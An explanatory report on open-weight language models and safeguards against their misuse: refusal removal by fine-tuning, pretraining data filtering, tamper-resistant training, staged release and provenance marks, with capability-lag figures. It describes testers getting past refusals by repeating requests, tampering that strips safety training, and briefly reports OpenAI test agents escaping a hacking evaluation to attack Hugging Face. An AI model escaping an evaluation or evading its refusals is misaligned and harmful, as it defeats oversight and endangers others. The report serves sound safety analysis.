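# Getting open-weight AI developers worldwide to adopt safety measures

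## What are open-weight models, and who releases them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Claude, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. As of late 2026, about a dozen companies in China, the United States and France publish notable open-weight language models, the best of which trail the best closed models by a few months.

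These companies are open-weight developers, organisations that train a model and publish its weights. They publish for different reasons and answer to different governments, so no single authority can make them all adopt a new safeguard. A safeguard is any measure in training, testing or release that aims to reduce the harm a model can do. It protects nobody until developers adopt it, which means applying it to the models they release, not just promising to.

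### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. The weights are the numbers inside that function, and a big model has hundreds of billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model. In the first stage, pretraining, they run enormous quantities of text through the model, compare each prediction with the text that actually followed, and adjust the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge. A later, much cheaper stage uses chosen examples to teach the model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests.

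Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change how it behaves. One popular method, LoRA, trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a user can adapt a general model to a specialized task with LoRA in hours on one high-end chip. Users can fine-tune a model to draft contracts for a law firm, or to stop refusing requests.

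A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing its training data or code. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for projects that release all three, as the American institute Ai2 does with its OLMo models. Few large developers do this. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An outsider who wants to know what a developer kept out of its training data therefore has to trust the developer's account or test the finished model.

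People can use an open-weight model without downloading it, by sending text to a copy hosted on someone else's servers and getting text back. The host may be the developer or an unrelated company that downloaded the weights. Many users rely on hosting because of the models' size. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more AI chips. Most people who are free to run it lack the means, but a compressed version of Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on a single data-centre chip.

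### What a developer gives up by publishing

The developer of a closed model can monitor requests for signs of misuse, run classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges), ban users, repair a safeguard when someone gets around it, and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer permanently loses these powers when it publishes a model's weights. Anyone can copy the weights, pass them on and run the model on a private system that nobody else can observe. The developer can still police its own hosted service, but a user it bans there can download the weights.

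The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the model, and these are often fragile. AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

Developers also keep some control through licences, at least on paper. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google have used for open models, allow nearly any use. Meta and MiniMax attach acceptable-use policies, and several developers require a separate agreement from companies above a revenue threshold. Lambert points out that courts have yet to test much of this licensing.

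Released weights cannot be recalled, and users value that permanence. A company can run the model privately, send no data back to the developer, and build on a model that nobody else can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs access to the weights. When Hugging Face, a platform that hosts model weights for download, came under cyberattack, it tried to use closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It defended itself with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, according to the Japanese outlet @IT, in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. However, users of open-weight models must take on work that the developer would otherwise do. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* lists infrastructure, cybersecurity, software updates and compliance.

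### Who publishes weights

When Amazon (2026) launched its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, it compared Ergo with six open-weight rivals, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Mistral Large 4. The table lists the main publishers.

| Developer | Country | Recent open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro, V4 Flash |
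| Alibaba | China | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | China | M3 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling, Inkling 2 Small |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss |
| Meta | United States | Llama family, Muse Spark Open |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4 |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron family |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 |

theCUBE Research reports that in the first seven months of 2026, Chinese developers repeatedly released larger open models than American labs did, with up to 2.78 trillion parameters. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models also lead in downloads, accounting for 41% of the past year's total on its platform.

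Alibaba accounts for most of that lead. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, reports in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models about 2.045 billion times from Hugging Face in 2026, up to mid-August, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba's headline figure is more than 3 billion. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives that as a six-month total, but CCPIT describes it as a cumulative count across all platforms, including China's ModelScope, which would explain why it is higher than the Hugging Face count.

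Counts of derivative models, which people make by modifying another developer's published weights, also need care. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, found 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its own site, compared with 82,506 for Google. Meta's total works out to roughly 58,000. New Qwen derivatives appeared at a rate of 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026.

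Download counts are only a loose guide to how much a model is used. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, developers had made only limited use of models from Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot at the start of 2026, while OpenAI's gpt-oss was doing well. But Moonshot and Z.ai have since made some of the most capable open-weight models, so those two companies would need to adopt any safeguard aimed at the most dangerous abilities. Reaching the most users would require Alibaba to adopt safeguards too.

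### Why they publish, and what they hold back

Training a model costs a great deal, and *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) collects Chinese founders' own explanations for giving theirs away. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek spoke of respect and called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". In March 2024, before Moonshot had published any weights for its Kimi models, its founder Yang Zhilin argued that a firm with the leading model would be irrational to give it away, but that laggards might. By August 2025 Moonshot had released Kimi K2, and Yang described the decision as a mix of belief and market strategy. He said open weights do little to improve the base model but bring in customers who build on it.

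Open weights are appealing partly because they make Chinese models easier to trust abroad. A foreign company that would never send its data to a Chinese server can run a Chinese model on its own servers. But Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* found that some organisations still could not use Qwen for branding or compliance reasons.

The largest firms make their money from products and services related to their open models. According to the research firm RedMonk, as summarised by @IT, Alibaba and Google use open models to draw customers to their clouds, and Nvidia uses them to sell hardware. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has similarly predicted that open models will create demand for computing. Amazon's stated reason for Ergo is that customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data.

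Kotasthane and colleagues reject the common theory that Chinese labs publish weights because US export controls leave them too few chips to serve users themselves. They argue that Chinese cloud providers have had spare capacity, and that Alibaba, which has more computing power than any other Chinese firm, is also the most prolific publisher of weights. This is a good argument against scarcity as the general explanation, but it is weaker for small labs, which may be short of chips even while large cloud companies have some to spare. State support also matters. In *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), Stanford HAI judged that the Chinese government had played a substantial role, but that its support was not guaranteed to continue.

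Companies with these motives can still withhold their best models, and several do. OpenAI and Google keep their flagships closed. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025 and launched Qwen4-Max only as a hosted service in November 2026 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Developers that do publish weights now take longer to release them after announcing a model, and RedMonk's analysis finds that commercial judgement has been replacing safety review as the reason for the delay. Kotasthane and colleagues expect the Chinese state to begin restricting releases around late 2028. Openness is a business decision that each company can revisit with every model, and Baidu, once committed to closed models, now publishes the weights of some flagships.

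### How far behind the closed models are they?

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. When a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, the lag is roughly how long the world has to prepare before a downloadable model has the same skill and far weaker safeguards.

AISI used two kinds of test to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest were suited to a technical person with little security experience, while the eight hardest typically require ten or more years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.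 DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

The second kind of test put models inside simulated computer networks and had them attempt an entire attack on their own. One test, called The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 and also fell short of a closed model from seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier.

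Together, the results give a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

AISI notes several limits to this finding. The tests cover only hacking, so they don't support conclusions about other abilities. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. There are few simulated networks, none with active defenders, and when a model stalls in one, it is unclear whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. AISI also declines to predict whether open-weight models will make the same large jump in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

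Later estimates for general ability are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score on a composite index and the day a major open-weight model with the same score had its weights released. Several flagship releases were two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. The lag keeps growing until a better open model arrives, so by December 3 Kimi's had reached 93 days. Mozilla's estimate, based on the length of task a model can complete, was 4.4 months in September. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, averaged 3 months.

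The real lag may be longer than these estimates. All the comparisons start from a closed model's public release, and a lab may have had the ability in private well before then. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months where the test data was public, but 8 to 10 months where it was private. One plausible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. The short estimates also describe the largest open models, which few people can run at home. In Mozilla's data, the best open model of any size scored only a few points below the top of the index, while the best model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

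The warning period is only between three and ten months, so a safeguard that takes longer than that to develop and spread will come too late for the first open-weight models that need it.

### What adopting a safeguard means

A closed developer that improves a safeguard can apply it to all its users at once, including those on models it released months ago. An open-weight developer has to build the safeguard into a model before publishing it, and its next chance to improve the safeguard is its next model. Each company decides for itself whether to include safeguards in each release, and including them once doesn't commit it to doing so again.

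Adding a safeguard to a new open-weight model doesn't change the earlier models people have already downloaded, or the derivatives built from them. Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, and people can keep building on the older ones. At 2026 rates, people add about 6,000 Qwen derivatives to Hugging Face every month.

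## Which safeguards still work after the weights are published?

Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published filters alongside their model weights to screen what users type and what the model writes back. These filters help a company that wants its chatbot to behave well. But as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out, anyone running the model on their own machines can leave the filters out, so they don't stop a user who means harm.

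Refusal training is part of the weights, but it is easy to remove by tampering, which means changing a downloaded model so that its safeguards weaken or disappear. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing compliance, and excluded any attack that lowered a model's score on a general-ability test by more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. Fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose sometimes weakens its refusals by accident.

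Casper and colleagues list five kinds of safeguard that a downloader can't just switch off: filtering the pretraining data, training the model to resist tampering, testing what a tampered version can do, releasing the model in stages, and marking it so people can trace it.

### Pretraining data filtering

Pretraining data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model not to share it, so a little further training brings the answers back. Someone who tampers with a filtered model also has to supply the missing knowledge.

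The fullest public test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which compared models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on either ordinary or filtered text. The filtering was meant to remove what the researchers call biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning fairly harmless facts about subjects such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses, which stand in for more dangerous facts.

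The filter has two stages. In the first, a program searched every training document for key terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents had too few matches to need further checking. The other 8.42% went to the second stage, where a small classifier separated documents about the target subjects from those that only shared their vocabulary. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing that went into training the model, and the full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

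In the main phase of pretraining, the researchers discarded every document the word list caught, 8.42% of the total, as a precaution. They tried the classifier in a shorter final phase, where it lowered the removal rate from 9.36% to 4.96% of documents.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. On the harder of two biothreat tests, which stops a model from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then trained the models further on text about the filtered subjects, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid one of those defences but taught the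 filtered models nothing about biothreats.

Filtering failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question, and the filtered models answered well. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself, although, as O'Brien and colleagues note, so could its user. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the filtered models from answering well. But no combination of defences worked when the models were both trained further and given helpful passages.

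The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think the text is the main obstacle, because the dataset they used in their attacks came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering hinders people without expertise the most. A specialist who could assemble the right dataset probably needs the model less.

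### Does filtering work in other models?

OpenAI had less success with filtering in gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. It reused filters from an earlier model and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut in biology data. With refusals trained out of both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

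This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because half a subject's literature may contain most of its facts. An experiment by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) supports this explanation. They labelled only half of their training data, so much of the unwanted material got past the filter. The filtered models learned about as much of the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model does in 85% of its training, so a filter has to catch nearly all of the unwanted material.

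Several 2026 studies examined how the effect of filtering training data changes as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical words and phrases but kept the rest of each document. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

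Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that filtering leaves a model too ignorant of a subject to recognise which questions to refuse. The model filtered word by word learned to refuse medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered one, but a model filtered by whole documents struggled to tell medical questions from ordinary ones.

Roland and colleagues found the same growth with size in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. That is good news for developers of larger models, but their biggest model was smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*. They say they have not checked whether the trend continues at the scale of the largest Chinese open-weight models, which have trillions of parameters.

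The newer evidence on tampering is less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at AISI, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave, and larger models lost more. But training on the missing sequences restored the ability for less than $80, even in a model with 3 billion parameters. Most of those sequences are public, so an attacker could easily find the data.

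Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters. Training on about 100,000 tokens of medical text was then enough for the model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood about 3,000 times as much text, but the measures differ. A model can improve on Glarou and Jaggi's test by picking up the general style and vocabulary of medical writing, while *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts. A filter's apparent durability therefore depends heavily on what the tester counts as recovery.

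### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Much of specialised biology consists of findings that nobody could work out from first principles, such as which reagent to use, at what temperature, and what went wrong in earlier attempts. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests that a model learns such details from particular documents, so a developer could filter those documents out of the training data without affecting ordinary use. The paper calls this an open research question, since a capable model might work out some of what was removed.

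Hacking depends much more on general skills. Breaking into a computer system requires reading code, spotting mistakes in it, running tools and keeping track of a long task, and a good programming assistant does all of these. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, it barely improved. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches, problems that have little to do with security. To filter out these general skills, a developer would have to remove much of the code and technical writing that makes its model useful. Attackers and defenders also need the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking among the abilities that filtering may not be able to isolate.

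Roland and colleagues got a clear effect from filtering cybersecurity material, but they removed research papers and measured how well the model predicted other papers of the same kind. The result doesn't show that the model would be worse at breaking into a network.

Filtering training data also does little to change a model's tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues review attempts to make models less toxic by removing toxic text from training data, which sometimes made the models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and that a model doesn't need such knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

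### What filtering costs, and who can check it

Filtering takes little compute, but a developer must decide on it before pretraining. Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes may show up only at the end of a long training run, and fixing them may require starting again. Filters also discard useful text. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removing medical text made the models slightly worse at biology.

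Some developers will want to keep the dangerous knowledge for customers they trust. Roland and colleagues' method allows this with a single training run by steering knowledge of each sensitive subject into its own small module. The developer can then delete a module from the published version and keep it in a private one. In their tests, deleting modules removed the knowledge roughly as well as filtering did, and better when half the labels were missing. They acknowledge that building the method into a commercial training system would take significant effort.

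Outsiders can't easily confirm that a developer filtered its data. They can ask the model questions, or train it on the missing subject and see how fast it learns, but a poor result could just mean the model was never good at biology. *Deep Ignorance* could isolate the effect of filtering because it compared filtered models with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, which a company is unlikely to train and publish just to allow that comparison. Developers could help by reporting what they removed and how, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading companies that mentioned filtering gave precise details.

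### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model hard to alter. Some methods scramble the model's internal response to harmful material. Others simulate tampering during training and reward the model for withstanding it. Developers can apply these methods after pretraining, so they are much easier to add late than a data filter.

Safeguards designed to withstand hostile training don't work very well. Casper and colleagues report that researchers often claim their defences withstand thousands of steps of such training, but the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Hossain and colleagues tested five hardened versions of one Llama model, and tampering defeated all five.

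Glarou and Jaggi had more success by starting earlier. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to train the model to be worse at predicting some of the documents they had removed. The model lost little general ability, and at 1 billion parameters, undoing the method took 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may keep growing with model size. But an attacker still needed only about 2 million tokens, roughly as much text as 20 novels. On medical exam questions, the method no longer did better than word-by-word filtering by the end of the longest attacks.

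Outsiders can check tamper resistance better than they can check filtering, because they can download the model and attack it. Hossain and colleagues have published their testing toolkit. One successful attack proves that a defence is weak, but if an attack fails, a different one might still work.

### Adversarial fine-tuning tests

In an adversarial fine-tuning test, a developer trains away its model's refusals before release to see what the model can then do. The results may give the developer a reason to hold back a dangerous model while it still can, but the test adds no protection to the weights.

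The best-known example is Wallace and colleagues' test of gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its abilities. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in hacking and in biology, where they used web browsing and specialist datasets.

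The biology version beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and lost to it on the rest. It was at most slightly better than existing open-weight models. In simulated computer networks, every model tested failed completely without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that even the tampered model fell short of "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI expects a model to add significantly to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI then published the weights.

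The hacking result no longer holds for open-weight models in general, as GLM-5.2's progress through AISI's simulated corporate network shows. The method still applies. Thinking Machines used a simpler version on Inkling, training away its refusals, and found that the modified model was no more dangerous than models already available.

Comparisons of this kind measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Wallace and colleagues point out that each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them failing the test. In their own comparison, they didn't give rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so they underestimated what those models could do.

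The cost of testing safeguards by imitating an attacker depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. Removing refusals is fairly cheap, but imitating a well-funded expert could cost millions of dollars and requires data that few companies have. After release, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test on the published weights and challenge the developer's conclusion. Outsiders can't tell from the weights whether the developer ran the test before release, so they need early access to confirm it. Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access for other safety tests.

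### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model through a controlled service and publishes the weights later if test results are good enough. Thinking Machines describes giving access to a small group, then opening a monitored public service, and then possibly publishing the weights. Before the weights are published, security teams can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Approved researchers can study its internals, and customers can fine-tune it on the company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and cut off access. Thinking Machines sells such a fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial interest in staged release as well as a safety one.

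A staged release provides protection only until the weights are published. After that, the remaining benefits are the fixes defenders made and the lessons the developer learned during the earlier stages. There is little evidence of how large those benefits are, and Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided which findings should justify moving to the next stage or halt the process.

Researchers have also proposed technical compromises between open and closed release, such as giving users most of a model while keeping a few layers on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues note that this slows the model down and that attackers may reconstruct the missing part. Another option is to publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, which are far too small to be useful here.

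For a company that already runs a hosted service, the main drawback of a staged release is delay, during which a rival may release something better. The delay can also bring in revenue, since customers who want the new model have to use the developer's own service. So outsiders can see when the service opened and when the weights were published, but not whether the developer spent the time between on safety work or on sales.

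### Provenance marks

Provenance marks help people work out where a model came from. A developer can train a model to respond in a distinctive way to certain inputs, or hide a faint statistical pattern in the weights. If a harmful derivative turns up later, the mark may show whose model it was built from. Marks don't prevent misuse, but they can help investigators trace it and developers enforce their licences.

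Casper and colleagues report that many identifying marks weaken under routine changes such as compression, fine-tuning or merging with another model. A stronger mark lasts longer but is easier to notice and may affect how the model behaves. Researchers can also infer whether one model was derived from another by comparing their weights, without needing a mark. Comparing one pair takes little compute, but mapping all the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

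A related idea, proof of training, could make it possible to verify filtering. A developer would use cryptography to prove that it left certain material out of its training data, without revealing the rest. But this currently takes too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of training data.

### What makes a safeguard easy to adopt

Commercial developers have the most reason to adopt a safeguard that costs little, preserves the model's performance, lets outsiders verify its use, and already has working tools. No safeguard has all four properties. Filtering does well on cost and performance, and it has the best evidence of making tampering harder. But a company can't easily prove that it filters thoroughly, and a competitor that filters badly can make the same claim.

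| Safeguard | Cost to the developer | Lost performance | Can outsiders verify it from the weights? | Ready tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | Under 1% of training compute for O'Brien and colleagues, but only possible before pretraining | Little, mostly in neighbouring subjects | Partly, by testing for missing knowledge | Published code, mainly for biology and medicine |
| Tamper-resistant training | Extra training, usually after pretraining | Often significant in the methods that last longest | Yes, by attacking the model | Many published methods, none reliable |
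| Adversarial fine-tuning test | Modest for removing refusals, up to millions of dollars for imitating an expert attacker | None | They can repeat it, but can't confirm it took place before release | Published toolkits, but little specialist data |
| Staged release | Delay, plus running a hosted service | None | No, though launch dates are public | Hosting is widely available, but there are no agreed criteria for moving on |
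| Provenance marks | Probably low | Small if the mark is faint | Yes, with the right detector, until changes erase the mark | Research methods, with no standard test of durability |

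## What safety measures have open-weight developers adopted so far?

OpenAI, Thinking Machines, Z.ai and Moonshot have each gone beyond refusal training at least once before publishing a model's weights. OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested what their models could do after being tampered with. Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks to work on security, and Moonshot removed hacking material from part of its training data. OpenAI took its measures in the summer of 2025, and the other three took theirs between July and October 2026.

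| Model | Weights published | What the developer did first |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Postponed the release for more tests, including adversarial fine-tuning |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Published no safety evaluation |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | Reported no hacking tests |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | Ran internal tests and adversarial fine-tuning, and brought in four outside testers |
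| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 27, 2026 | Waited 11 days, for technical reasons |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | August 27, 2026 | Announced no waiting period |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 28, 2026 | Held the weights for two weeks of security work |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 4, 2026 | Removed hacking data from the later stages of training |

### OpenAI and Thinking Machines

On July 12, 2025, a day after Moonshot released Kimi K2, OpenAI indefinitely postponed its own open-weight model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it needed more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. OpenAI released the model the next month as gpt-oss and published the results of the adversarial fine-tuning tests, which is consistent with Altman's explanation. Kimi K2 may also have given OpenAI a commercial reason to wait, but that is only a guess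 from the dates.

A year later, Thinking Machines ran a broader set of tests on Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. Its staff tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could apply that knowledge. The staff also tried direct requests for harmful content, and mixed harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

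Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to its model. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no ability that added meaningfully to the risk from existing open-weight models, and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. The company's account of the tests gives no scores.

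Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework for its fine-tuning study, so at least one competitor has adopted a safeguard that OpenAI published. But neither company found a reason in its tests to withhold its model, and outsiders don't know whether either would have done so after a bad result.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

A developer can match the safeguards of other open-weight models without doing much. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Z.ai reported no hacking results of its own when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI tested the model and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that attack software by using a flaw in it. The safeguards also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI used for comparison. However, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist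 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, better than other Chinese models CAISI had tested.

In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, as reported in TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI's finding suggests that the model blocked some biology questions, but the two groups used different tasks.

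A model that refuses little can also help defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM in response to an attack by OpenAI's test agents, which had escaped from a hacking evaluation, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available to users on July 16, 2026, and promised to release the weights by July 27. Moonshot said in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that it was using the time in between to settle technical details with hosting companies and open-source maintainers. On July 23, AISI and CAISI published a joint study of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

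The main test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model tries to reach a series of milestones, from crashing the program to running any code on the target. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never reached the final milestone, while the most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

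The institutes also gave K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

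The institutes call these results preliminary. They ran only a selection of tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, not how easily a member of the public could misuse them.

Moonshot published the weights on schedule, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. K3's relative weakness at hacking may have been an accident. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude outputs would contain few examples of hacking. If so, Anthropic's safeguards limited K3's hacking ability more than Moonshot's did.

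Moonshot has disclosed little that would help outsiders check what safety measures it has adopted. The K3 model card hosted by NVIDIA lists the training and testing data as undisclosed.

Independent testers of K3 must also choose which setup to test. Agarwal (2026) compared Moonshot's hosted service, which has a filter, with a copy of the published weights that another company ran without one. The results differed enough that Agarwal considers single scores too unstable to base policy on. Agarwal also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning in the second setup, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. Still, because the downloaded model comes without a filter, testing only the hosted service could make K3 look safer than it is.

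### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced its flagship model GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. It said it was doing this because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the meantime, it offered selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

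The delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights seems to have restricted downloads more than use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights came out, lists the model as already available to Z.ai's subscribers and through its paid developer service.

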